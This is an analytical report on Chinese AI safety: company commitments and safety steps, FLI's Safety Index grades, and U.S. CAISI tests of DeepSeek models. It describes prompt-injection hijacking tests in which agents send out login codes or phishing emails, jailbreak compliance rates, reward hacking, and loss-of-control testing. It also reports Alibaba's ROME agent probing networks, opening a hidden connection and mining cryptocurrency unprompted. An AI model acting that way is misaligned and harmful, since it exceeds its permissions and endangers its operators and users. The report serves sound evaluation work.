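Chinese companies have also made voluntary safety commitments. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a domestic set of commitments organised by an industry alliance under CAICT, a state research institute. The text closely resembles the 2024 Seoul commitments, whose signatories agreed to publish a safety framework, a policy stating which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that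 companies renewed and slightly widened the Chinese commitments in July 2025, with a little more emphasis on frontier risks. DeepSeek was absent the second time. It may have objected to something, or it may avoid such events.

AI Frontiers found that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them by October 2025. It called compliance elsewhere "patchy", which is better than none but means that some foreign companies had also broken their commitments. This finding doesn't depend on a Western idea of safety, because the Chinese signatories chose to make the commitments and outsiders can check whether a company has published a policy.

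The renewal took place under the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which Chinese institutions launched in Paris in February 2025 as a counterpart to the British and American safety institutes. Its leaders include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science; and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council. Its founding document calls for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans".

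CnAISDA has less substance than its leadership suggests. In autumn 2025 it had no staff or budget of its own and no Chinese-language website, and its official telephone number belonged to Tsinghua University. Its Chinese name means "network" rather than "association". Its members do the technical work, while the association mostly represents China abroad. It also hosted the first plenary on AI safety at the World AI Conference in 2025, where the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*.

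Paul Triolo, who attended the 2026 conference, suggests that foreigners who kept asking where China's safety institute was had asked the wrong question. They were looking for a single agency like their own, whereas Beijing was spreading the work among laboratories, universities and standards bodies. This is a fair example of mirror-imaging. It doesn't remove the underlying problem, however, which is whether anyone independent can examine a model before its release. Triolo himself considers the Shanghai AI Laboratory the most technically capable of these bodies, but finds little public evidence that it can demand early access to a model from Alibaba or DeepSeek. It also builds models that compete with theirs. (Britain's institute has depended on developers' consent for early access as well, but it doesn't sell a rival model.)

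The most complete Chinese safety framework comes from the Shanghai laboratory, which published it with Concordia AI in July 2025. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings of a dangerous capability and "red lines" that a model must not cross. The two also published test results for Chinese and foreign models, using software from Britain's institute. Jack Clark of Anthropic saw this as a sign that Chinese and Western evaluators were coming to study the same risks in similar ways. The framework shows that Chinese researchers understand the problem and don't find the approach foreign. But it binds only the laboratory, which doesn't decide when DeepSeek or Moonshot releases a model.

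### What the companies have done

Until late 2025, the leading developers had published very little on dangerous capabilities. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, found that none of them had published a safety policy. In autumn 2026, several companies took publicly visible steps.

| Developer | Step reported by December 2026 | Effect once people have the weights |
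|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Reviewed GLM-5.3 and released it in stages | None, beyond the time gained |
| Moonshot | Reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's cyber abilities | Lasting, if the ability itself is weaker |
| Tencent | Limited cyber training data for Hy4 and published outside tests | Fairly lasting, since an attacker has to teach the model what it lacks |
| DeepSeek | Had a third party test V4 Pro for loss of control | The results inform users but protect nobody directly |
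| ByteDance | Set up a department for alignment and dangerous capabilities | Does not arise for Doubao, which is closed |
| Alibaba | Added guardrails and kept its strongest version closed | Users can weaken guardrails in an open version |

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is the best-documented case. The company launched the model in mid-August and promoted its hacking ability. It said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers. Z.ai presented this as help for defenders. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) was less favorable, saying that Chinese laboratories were making open models better at cyber work while some American laboratories were slowing down over security risks.

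Z.ai then held back the weights because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The weights were public by October, so the delay lasted no more than about two months. A delay can help if defenders use the hosted model to find flaws before attackers get a copy that nobody monitors. But many organisations take longer than two months to install a fix, and they will still be vulnerable when attackers get the weights. Even so, Z.ai changed a release because of a dangerous capability, which critics had said Chinese developers did not do.

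Moonshot and Tencent tried to make the models themselves less dangerous. Moonshot reduced the cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a step that Concordia AI featured in its briefing of 29 October. If Moonshot weakened the ability itself, someone who downloaded such a model would find the ability harder to restore than if the model had only been trained to refuse. But people can still download the older K3, which is better at hacking.

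Tencent limited the cybersecurity material in the training data for Hy4, which it launched on 4 November. Chang (2026) reports in *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* that this was meant to reduce the risk of misuse in cyberattacks and harmful biological research. Tencent (2026) promised to publish system cards with the weights. These cards describe a model's tests and their results. The main card is 81 pages long and includes independent evaluations of frontier risks, which Thorbecke says is a first for a major Chinese AI company.

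Removing cyber skills from a model also hurts defenders, who need them too. One of Graylin's co-authors recounts that after the OpenAI incident at Hugging Face, someone used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 for the defence because an American closed model had refused to help. Z.ai's approach keeps the benefit for defenders but leaves the risk in place, while Tencent's reduces both. Western developers face the same choice, and it would be wrong to treat either approach as a sign of Chinese carelessness.

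DeepSeek has changed the most since late 2025. It did not appear to have run any safety tests before releasing V3.2 that December, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. It may have run tests without publishing them. Chinese law might not have required new ones, because the filing system mostly doesn't cover later versions of a registered model. DeepSeek had published safety tests for an earlier model, R1, in the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, and rated that model's safety as moderate. The *Nature* version came out eight months after people had begun downloading R1.

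Thorbecke reported in December 2026 that a third party had tested whether DeepSeek's V4 Pro could escape human control. DeepSeek had released V4 in April. If the test took place after that, its results could still be used to warn users and improve the next model, but they came too late to affect the decision to release V4.

DeepSeek has also worked on reward hacking, which Concordia AI covered in its briefing of 15 October. Reward hacking happens when a model in reinforcement learning finds a way to collect its reward without doing the work. For example, a coding agent might alter the test that checks its program. Safety researchers worry that a model rewarded for this learns to cheat more generally. *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) reports that two-thirds of the training tasks that the Chinese company Xiaomi published for its MiMo v2.6 model had leaks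 in their code change histories that may let a model look up the answer.

Work on reward hacking is only moderate evidence that a company cares about catastrophic risk, because a model that fakes its results is also a bad product. DeepSeek would have a commercial reason to fix the problem even if it had no interest in safety. American developers have the same commercial reason, but they often get credit for this work as safety research.

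According to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026), ByteDance created a top-level unit for "AI data and safety" in August 2026, but the unit mostly collects, cleans and generates training data. A unit more relevant to safety followed in October, when ByteDance's research laboratory, Seed, announced a Model-Alignment & Preparedness department in an internal email. The Chinese news site The Paper obtained the email, and TechNode relayed the story. The department's task is to keep models within human intentions and safety constraints, especially when they act as agents. The Paper described it as the first such department at a Chinese frontier laboratory, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026).

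Seed set out to hire ten researchers for ByteDance's AI safety team, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drike* (2026). That would be a small team at most companies of ByteDance's size, but CMLKevin and Sun estimate that the main Chinese developers each have only five to ten people working on alignment and harm reduction. If so, ten more would at least double the number at ByteDance. Their estimate is rough and rests partly on conversations with employees. They are also looking for funding to supply the help they say is missing.

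Alibaba's record is the hardest to interpret. Thorbecke cites its decision to keep a more powerful version closed as one sign of greater seriousness about safety. But Alibaba makes money by selling access to its best models and had kept several closed before, so the decision is weak evidence of caution unless the company publishes a safety reason for it.

None of these steps amounts to a safety framework. Tencent's system card describes what testers found in one model, but it doesn't commit the company to delay or cancel a release if testers find something worse, as a framework would.

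### Whether a shortage of chips explains the gaps

Several people in the Chinese industry told Graylin that American export controls make their models less safe. They argued that developers with too few chips have fewer left for testing and are more likely to cut corners, and that Washington would sell them more chips if it really cared about safety.

The argument is weak as an explanation for missing tests. Tests need little computing power compared with training, and publishing a safety policy needs none. The short cyber tasks that Britain's AI Security Institute uses take at most 875 million tokens for one model. A model the size of DeepSeek's V3 performs about two operations per token for each of the 37 billion parameters it uses, so the whole set takes around 6.5 × 10¹⁹ operations. Pretraining V3 took about 50,000 times as many. Chips work less efficiently when they generate text, but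 even if that made the tests take a hundred times as much chip time, they would add only 0.2% to the chip time used for pretraining.

The shortage could matter more for research that compares safety methods by training a model repeatedly. It may also add to the pressure to release quickly. But CMLKevin and Sun describe a different bottleneck, the companies' priorities. They report from conversations with employees that project leaders want senior researchers to work on capabilities, and that people widely believe companies would lose too much by slowing development. Safety staff at American companies would find these priorities familiar.

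### Whether regulation fills the gap

Defenders of the Chinese approach can argue, with some justification, that the state requires safety measures that American companies only promise to take. No American federal law makes a company pass a test before launching a chatbot, and a company can rewrite its own policy whenever competition gets tougher. The American approach is no longer purely voluntary, however, since California has required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026. An assessor who looks only for published policies will miss state regulation, which is the main way Chinese companies are held accountable for their models.

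The compulsory safety requirements mostly cover speech. Graylin found that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as compliance, doing what the rules require and already considering them burdensome. Contacts close to the regulators told him that officials paid little attention to chemical, biological and nuclear misuse. If companies do little more than the law requires, and the law hardly mentions catastrophic risks, then nobody has to deal with those risks. AI Safety in China reports that in late 2025 a state-affiliated think tank accepted that people might lose control of AGI, but ranked the risk as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near future. That ranking reflects a judgement about probability that some Western experts share, rather than a quirk of translation.

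Triolo left the same conference with a more favourable impression. He thought officials were beginning to change their thinking on cyber and biological risks and on loss of control, and he called Xi's remarks on safety groundbreaking. Graylin had expected proposals about loss of control to make little progress with Beijing, but TC260 gave the subject a prominent place two months later. So far, what officials have written supports Triolo's view, although enforcement remains closer to what Graylin expected.

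The companies' own steps fit the idea that they respond to signals from the state. Xi spoke in July, TC260 published its framework in September, and ByteDance, Moonshot and Tencent acted in October and November. This timing doesn't prove a connection, because the companies had other reasons to show that they were careful. They had just watched American models break into real systems, and Washington was considering restrictions on Chinese models.

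Beijing could close much of the gap without building a new system. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* argues that published safety policies would serve the Party's stated goals and that the government already has the tools to require them. The filing process is the obvious tool, because developers already have to wait for it before launch. TC260 could add cyber and biological tests to the 31 content risks. Filing would still miss models that a company publishes only for foreigners. The draft export rules of October 2026 would reach some of those models, since the rules cover malicious code and the discovery of software flaws. China's first binding rules on dangerous capabilities may therefore be trade controls rather than safety rules.

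China's legislature included an AI law in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has not published an official draft. A proposal led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would create a dedicated regulator and require licenses for high-risk work. Officials have also recently announced plans for legislation covering the full life cycle of AI systems. If the resulting law requires tests for dangerous capabilities, companies that treat safety as compliance will have to run them.

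## How the AI Safety Index grades Chinese companies

None of the three Chinese companies among the nine graded in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) scored higher than D-. The institute (FLI) publishes the index about twice a year, and newspapers report it widely. The table gives the companies' scores from this July 2026 edition and from the December 2025 edition, FLI's *AI Safety Index* (2025). An A is worth 4 points, a B 3, a C 2, a D 1 and an F 0. A plus adds about a third of a point, and a minus subtracts the same amount.

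| Company | Dec 2025 | July 2026 | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
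| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba | 0.98 | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | – | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

DeepSeek's score fell by more than half, though its practices may not have got worse. Between the editions, two reviewers left the panel, one joined, and FLI added two indicators. The panel also became stricter about risk assessment in general, since Anthropic and OpenAI both dropped from B to C+ on it. Small differences in score mean even less, so Z.ai's lead of 0.01 over Alibaba is not worth interpreting.

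### How reviewers reach a grade

FLI's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, mostly from public documents such as technical reports, company policies, benchmark results and news coverage. FLI also sent each company a 35-question survey in April 2026. Seven outside experts then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in each of their assigned domains, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. FLI averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domains, so the four indicators on safety frameworks together count as much as the ten on information sharing.

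The index covers only part of the Chinese industry and does not grade Moonshot, MiniMax, Tencent or ByteDance. FLI chose companies partly by their position on a popularity leaderboard on 11 April, but kept DeepSeek for one more edition although it had fallen out of the top ten. The index uses evidence only up to 3 June, so it does not reflect Z.ai's decision to delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 or anything the other companies did that autumn.

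### What the indicators measure

| What the indicator measures | Number | Examples | Chinese results |
|---|---|---|---|
| How models behave in tests | 4 | Four collections of safety benchmarks | Good for Alibaba and Z.ai, weaker for DeepSeek |
| Product features and past conduct | 5 | Watermarks, privacy, incidents, military use | Mixed |
| Safety work, judged mainly from what companies disclose | 23 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, safety frameworks, whistleblowing policies | Very little to grade |
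| Participation in schemes | 5 | EU code, G7 reporting, FLI's own survey | Low |

Only four of the 37 indicators measure how a model behaves when tested, and all four are in the "current harms" domain. Some indicators could go in more than one row, but moving them would not remove the imbalance.

The Chinese companies do far better on those four tests than you would expect from their overall grades. Higher scores are better on all the tests below except the last, where lower is better. FLI had no results for Meta's model.

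| Company and model | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | CAIS dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 |
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 |
| xAI, Grok 4.3 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3.6 Max preview | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.1 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 |
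| DeepSeek, V4 Pro | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 |
| Mistral, Large 3 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 |

Alibaba has the best score on HELM Safety, a Stanford test of whether models refuse harmful requests and avoid prejudice. Z.ai has the best score on AIR-Bench, which contains 5,694 requests that a model should refuse under laws and company policies. If we rank the eight companies on each test and average their ranks, Alibaba comes third and Z.ai fourth, ahead of xAI and Google.

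These averages hide important weaknesses. The CAIS dashboard, from the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, includes hazardous virology questions that experts think a model should refuse. DeepSeek's model answered all of them, and Alibaba's and Z.ai's answered more than 98%. (FLI calls the figure a refusal rate, but since lower is better, it must be the share that a model answered.) Anthropic's model answered 42%. Google's Gemini answered as many as Alibaba's, so this failure is not limited to Chinese models. Z.ai's high score on AIR-Bench may also reflect too much caution, because its GLM-5.1 model scored only 0.46 on a part of HELM Safety that tests whether a model stays helpful while avoiding harm.

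The averages also don't cover the same tests for every company. Gemini scored zero on HELM's test of social prejudice, which accepts only exact matches, so the zero may come from a formatting fault. Gemini's average of 0.87 leaves out that zero, while DeepSeek's average includes its 0.49 on the same test. Without that test, DeepSeek averages 0.89, slightly ahead of Google. Alibaba benefited because the CAIS results lack its score for resisting attempts to hijack an AI agent. On the five remaining tests, DeepSeek does slightly better than Alibaba.

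The evidence from the indicators on products and past conduct is more mixed. DeepSeek left a database of more than a million records, including users' conversations, open to anyone on the internet. It secured the database within about half an hour of hearing from the researchers who found it, but never replied to them. China's own National Cyber Security Information Centre said Z.ai's chatbot collected more personal data than users had authorised, so that complaint can't be attributed to Western assumptions.

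While Alibaba was training an agent called ROME, the agent began probing internal networks, opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used Alibaba's chips to mine cryptocurrency, all without being told to. Alibaba's firewall caught the activity, and the researchers described it in a paper. The reviewers gave Alibaba credit for handling the problem properly and being open about it.

The reviewers' treatment of military use, a new indicator in this edition, makes crude prejudice less likely. American officials accuse all three Chinese companies of helping China's armed forces, but the reviewers explicitly held military work against only Anthropic.

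### Where the low grades come from

The Chinese companies lose most of their points on the 23 indicators that depend on disclosure. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence that DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba had tested whether their main models could help with biological weapons, conduct AI research autonomously or deceive their developers. None of the three had a safety framework, a public whistleblowing policy or a public scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws.

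How a company presents a test result can determine whether FLI treats it as evidence of risk assessment. Z.ai's technical report on GLM-5 gave the model's score on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws in real software, and FLI judged the score irrelevant to risk assessment. Anthropic ran the same test on Opus 4.7, and FLI listed it as evidence of risk assessment because it appeared in a chapter on cyber risk. The distinction is reasonable up to a point, since Z.ai presented its score as an achievement and did not say what score would have been worrying. Still, Z.ai had measured a dangerous capability, and it received an F for risk assessment.

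The Chinese companies did no worse than the others on two indicators. None of the nine companies in the index had run a trial to test whether its current main model helps people do dangerous things they could not do otherwise, and none had hired outsiders to review its safety tests.

The five indicators on joining schemes are the easiest to criticise. A company could satisfy at least four of them without making its models safer. One covers reporting to the G7, of which China is not a member. Another covers the EU's code of practice, which the winter edition had advised all three Chinese companies to consider signing. Two others reward cooperation with FLI itself, by answering its survey or by endorsing a statement against building superintelligence that FLI organised in October 2025.

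But these five indicators can't explain much of the gap. They make up half of one domain, and that domain is a sixth of the score. With equal weights, a company that went from zero to full marks on all five would gain about 0.33 points. Z.ai would rise to 1.21 and still trail Meta.

### What moves when disclosure counts for less

Removing safety frameworks and information sharing, the two domains that rely most on published documents, hardly changes the ranking. The new scores are approximate because the domain grades are rounded letters, but the published totals limit how far off they can be. Meta must average at least 1.05 on the other four domains, and neither Alibaba nor Z.ai can average more than 0.9, so Meta stays ahead of both. xAI and DeepSeek become too close to rank against each other.

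The order changes only if the companies are ranked on "current harms" alone. Alibaba and Z.ai then tie for fourth, one step below Google and OpenAI. Meta drops to a tie with DeepSeek, and xAI and Mistral tie for last.

This doesn't show that Chinese models are safer than Meta's, because the reviewers had no benchmark results for Meta. Its D- reflects other evidence, including a $375 million jury verdict over misleading consumers about child safety. The reviewers also marked down OpenAI and Google over lawsuits alleging that chatbots had encouraged people to kill themselves. Such evidence comes from courts and journalists. Chinese users may suffer similar harm, but FLI is less likely to learn of it because China censors its press. The Chinese companies' grades in this domain are therefore probably somewhat too high, though their grades in the other domains may be too low.

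DeepSeek and Z.ai publish the weights of their best models, which counts against them on the indicator for protecting safeguards but in their favour on the one for privacy.

### How the index treats Chinese regulation

FLI gave the reviewers a summary of Chinese rules for each domain so that they would not rely on "assumptions derived from US and Europe contexts". It also acknowledged that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary promises partly because their regulators have different expectations. It did not claim to know whether American companies are more likely to keep their own promises than Chinese companies are to follow draft standards.

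In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) reported that Chinese rules on labelling AI content and reporting incidents gave Chinese companies "stronger baseline accountability" than Western ones on some indicators. In July, FLI credited all three Chinese companies with watermarking because of the national labelling standard, while it found no text watermark at Meta, xAI or Mistral. It cited the standard and the government's efforts to enforce it, but no test of whether DeepSeek's or Alibaba's output carried the labels. The reviewers could easily have made the mistake of treating a legal duty as proof of compliance, which would have favoured the Chinese companies.

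In December, FLI listed Z.ai's willingness to defer to outside authorities in an emergency as a sign of progress. By July the tone had changed, and the recommendations described leaving existential safety entirely to the government as "complete passivity". The two judgements are compatible, since a company can let officials take charge in a crisis and still do its own research beforehand. But a Chinese executive could reasonably be unsure how much deference FLI wants.

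The criticism of passivity assumes that companies should take the lead on safety and not wait for the state, which people in Beijing and some in Brussels may reject. But the criticism holds up without that assumption, because by FLI's own account China had no binding national rule that dealt with the risks of frontier AI or set out how companies should assess them.

FLI has a weaker case for discounting what Chinese companies do in response to regulation. It writes that each company's rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership". Yet it also observes that American companies published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. FLI did not make a similar remark about those frameworks, although they also reflect a regulatory environment.

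The three Chinese companies also received the same recommendations, word for word, while every other company received its own list. The shared recommendations were to publish a safety framework, stop deferring passively to regulators and adopt a whistleblowing policy. Their text implies that there were no reported whistleblowing incidents, although the same report criticises Alibaba for retaliating against a whistleblower in a sexual assault case. Treating three rival companies as one is the single-actor mistake, but it affected the advice more than the grades, since DeepSeek's score is about half of Z.ai's or Alibaba's.

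### Silence and weak practice

Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not answer the survey, and they have four of the five lowest scores. One explanation is that companies with little to report are less likely to respond. Another is that reviewers marked them down for not describing work they had done. The scores alone don't show which explanation is right. Reviewers also disagreed about how to interpret a lack of information about whistleblowing. Some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation there.

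Z.ai is the most useful case because it answered FLI's questions. It said it had commissioned no outside safety tests before releasing GLM-5, so on that point the lack of evidence reflects a real lack of testing. It also reported a safety team of more than ten technical staff, who work on immediate product safety, such as blocking attempts to get around the model's refusals. Z.ai therefore seems to do ordinary product safety work and little on catastrophic risk. This is only one company's answer, but it makes large hidden programmes at the other two companies less likely.

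The report may also credit Alibaba with another company's survey answers. It describes emergency drills and a round-the-clock duty roster under Alibaba's name and cites the company survey, which Alibaba did not return. The entry may belong to Z.ai, whose incident response FLI praises in its summary. If the reviewers accepted the entry as Alibaba's, Alibaba's grade for current harms is a little too high.

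The Future of Life Institute (FLI) acknowledges in its section on limitations that it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice. It also has to assume that companies' official reports are true. That assumption favors the companies that publish most, and FLI's own findings cast doubt on it. The reviewers found that leaders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI talked about safety in ways that did not match their companies' conduct. FLI concluded that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice", although much of its index relies on them.

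There is still a good argument for grading disclosure. Outsiders can check a published test, and they can more easily hold a company to account if it has promised to stop at a certain threshold. Publishing a policy also takes little effort. On its website, the Future of Life Institute introduces its recommendations as ways for companies to raise their scores "with relatively modest effort". This is meant as encouragement, but it also means that a company could raise its score faster by writing documents than by changing its models.

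### Whether national bias explains the grades

Mistral is the best comparison for the Chinese companies. It is a European developer that publishes the weights of its best model, has no safety framework and ignored the survey, and it came last. xAI, an American company, finished behind both Z.ai and Alibaba. Bias against China alone would not explain either result. A preference for companies that write long public reports, which hurts Mistral as much as DeepSeek, would explain the order much better.

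One of the seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, works in Beijing, where he is a professor at Renmin University and runs an AI safety institute. The others work in the United States, Canada and Britain. FLI keeps individual grades secret, so outsiders can't tell whether Zeng judged the Chinese companies differently. His influence was limited in any case, because if all seven reviewers graded a domain, one of them grading a company a whole grade higher would raise its average by only 0.14 of a grade.

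Other ratings are of limited use for checking the index's grades. FLI took its indicators for safety frameworks, and much of the evidence behind them, from the research group SaferAI. It also used AILabWatch's list of published safety research, so agreement with either group's ratings would partly reflect shared source material. FLI also mentions Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which is designed to measure disclosure, and an OECD report that summarises what companies submitted to the G7 scheme. A Chinese company that tested its models carefully but told only its regulator would score badly on the Stanford index and be missing from the OECD report.

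## Government tests of security, safeguards and political content

An evaluator who can download a model doesn't have to rely on what its developer publishes. In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. No government agency had published such a comprehensive comparison before, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek*.

The assignment was political from the start. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate China's frontier models, and its duties include assessing "adversary AI systems" and "malign foreign influence". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, announced that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Republican congressman Darin LaHood told Axios he hoped the report would win support for a ban on DeepSeek on government devices.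 Testers who are told in advance that a company is an adversary may be tempted to present its flaws harshly, so the measurements need checking separately from the announcement.

The DeepSeek models were R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1. The American ones were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Hansen (2025) points out that CAISI left out xAI's Grok, which others had found to produce misinformation and hateful language.

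### What the security tests measured

Attackers can plant instructions in the emails, web pages and files that an AI agent reads as it works. CAISI explains that in a hijacking test, evaluators give an agent an ordinary task and hide a malicious instruction in the data it has to read. The agent fails if it carries out the hidden instruction. CAISI used a public framework called AgentDojo for this test, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025).

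In simulated tests, agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to obey malicious instructions as agents running on American frontier models. The rates behind this ratio were not tiny. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that the original R1 tried to send out users' login codes in 37% of these tests, compared with 4% for the American models. V3.1 sent simulated phishing emails in 48% of attempts and the leading American model in none, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

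The other security test used jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get round a model's refusals. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Jailbreaking mainly threatens whoever the user wants to harm, unlike hijacking, where the company that uses the agent is mainly at risk.

### Hartford's objections

Eric Hartford, a developer of "uncensored" models, called the report a "political hit piece". Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, makes about half a dozen specific charges, some of them fair. (Someone who makes uncensored models is unlikely to be impressed by a high refusal rate.)

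Hartford correctly says that CAISI's report contains no evidence of spyware or hidden backdoors in DeepSeek's weights, and CAISI did not claim to have found any. The report's security findings concern how easily other people can misuse or trick the models. Hartford is mostly answering rumours that spread online after the report came out.

Hartford also accuses CAISI of blurring the difference between DeepSeek's app, which sends users' data to China, and a downloaded copy, which does not. The difference is real, but a downloaded copy can still be hijacked. If a company runs R1 on its own machines and connects it to staff email, a planted message can make it send passwords to the attacker. Ticong reports that CAISI ran the models from their weights (which can't be true of GPT-5 or Opus 4, because their weights are not public). The DeepSeek results therefore apply to the local use that Hartford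 recommends. Hartford suggests that readers download the model and watch their network traffic while it answers, but they would see nothing because a model without tools can't send anything.

CAISI's comparison included gpt-oss, an open-weight model, so the charge that it compared DeepSeek with no other open models is partly wrong. Gpt-oss scored lower than DeepSeek's V3.1 on most capability tests but higher on hacking. CAISI's announcement combines the American models' security results, without a separate figure for gpt-oss. According to Ticong, the American models complied with between 5% and 12% of jailbroken requests. If gpt-oss was among them, it complied with at most 12%, which is hard to reconcile with Hartford's remark that it is "hilariously easy to jailbreak". The hijacking result compares DeepSeek only with "frontier" models, a term that may exclude gpt-oss.

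Hartford is right that Meta's Llama and the French company Mistral's models were missing. Other tests partly fill this gap. In early 2025 the networking company Cisco tried an automated jailbreaking program on R1, Llama 3.1 and four closed American models. SecurityWeek reports that only R1 failed every time. But Cisco used just 50 requests, so a model that refused one of them would have had a 98% failure rate. Being the only model at 100% therefore does not prove that R1 was much worse than Llama.

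A more recent test by the cloud company Ubicloud suggests that the problem is specific to DeepSeek, not common to open-weight or Chinese models. For resisting planted instructions, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 100, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 99.8, Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 99.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 59. Ubicloud used only ten scenarios, so the small differences among the top three mean nothing, but DeepSeek's score is far enough below the rest to matter.

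Hartford's remaining charges are smaller:

- He objects to secret benchmarks. CAISI did use private ones, including its test of political content, but the hijacking framework and many of the capability tests were public.
- He writes that CAISI gave no method for its claim about cost. In fact it compared V3.1 with GPT-5-mini on 13 benchmarks and found GPT-5-mini 35% cheaper on average. The weakness is that CAISI announced this as a finding about "comparable U.S. models" when it rests on one small model.
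- He wanted a comparison with early American models such as GPT-3. That would help in judging how a young company is progressing, but not in choosing a model for a bank today.

He also attributes the jailbreak result to DeepSeek having spent less on safety training. That may well be true, but it does not refute the result.

### A contest in which an American model came last

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. The models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI, Amazon, Meta, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Contestants did not know which model they were attacking. Attempts succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%), so every Chinese model did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

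These rates are much lower than those in the DeepSeek report because the contest counted every attempt, including beginners' failures, and usually required a successful attack to leave no trace in the agent's final answer. CAISI's later hijacking tests instead pick the most effective attack for each model, which is closer to what a determined attacker would do. The contestants could choose where to focus their effort, so small differences between models are unreliable. Even so, the contest is good evidence that being American does not make a model secure.

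CAISI staff co-authored the paper. In its summary, *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, CAISI reminds readers that DeepSeek's models did badly in its earlier evaluation but does not mention that Gemini came last in the contest. The summary is accurate, but someone who read only that would get the wrong idea of which countries' models have this problem.

CAISI also found serious flaws in an OpenAI agent. Its testers combined ordinary software vulnerabilities with a hijacking attack, and the combination worked about half the time. OpenAI described this in a post about its collaboration with the government, whereas CAISI presented the hijacking flaws in DeepSeek's models as a possible risk to national security. The different treatment is partly justified, because OpenAI can repair a product that it hosts and DeepSeek can't repair copies that people have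 already downloaded. But the same concern would apply to any open model, including an American one.

### How CAISI scored political content

CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives as the American models. According to Daily Security Review, the testers asked 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. They then checked each answer against a list of CCP talking points. In a later evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI defined its "CCP alignment score" as the percentage of listed talking points a model endorses on each question, averaged across questions.

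According to Ticong, V3.1 scored 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, while the American models scored 2–3%. The headline's "four times" therefore fits V3.1's answers in Chinese, but the ratio in English was about two to one. The gap between languages was even larger for Kimi K2 Thinking, which scored about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI had expanded its question set by then, so Kimi's scores can't be compared with V3.1's. An American business that uses these models in English will encounter much less propaganda than someone who uses them in Chinese.

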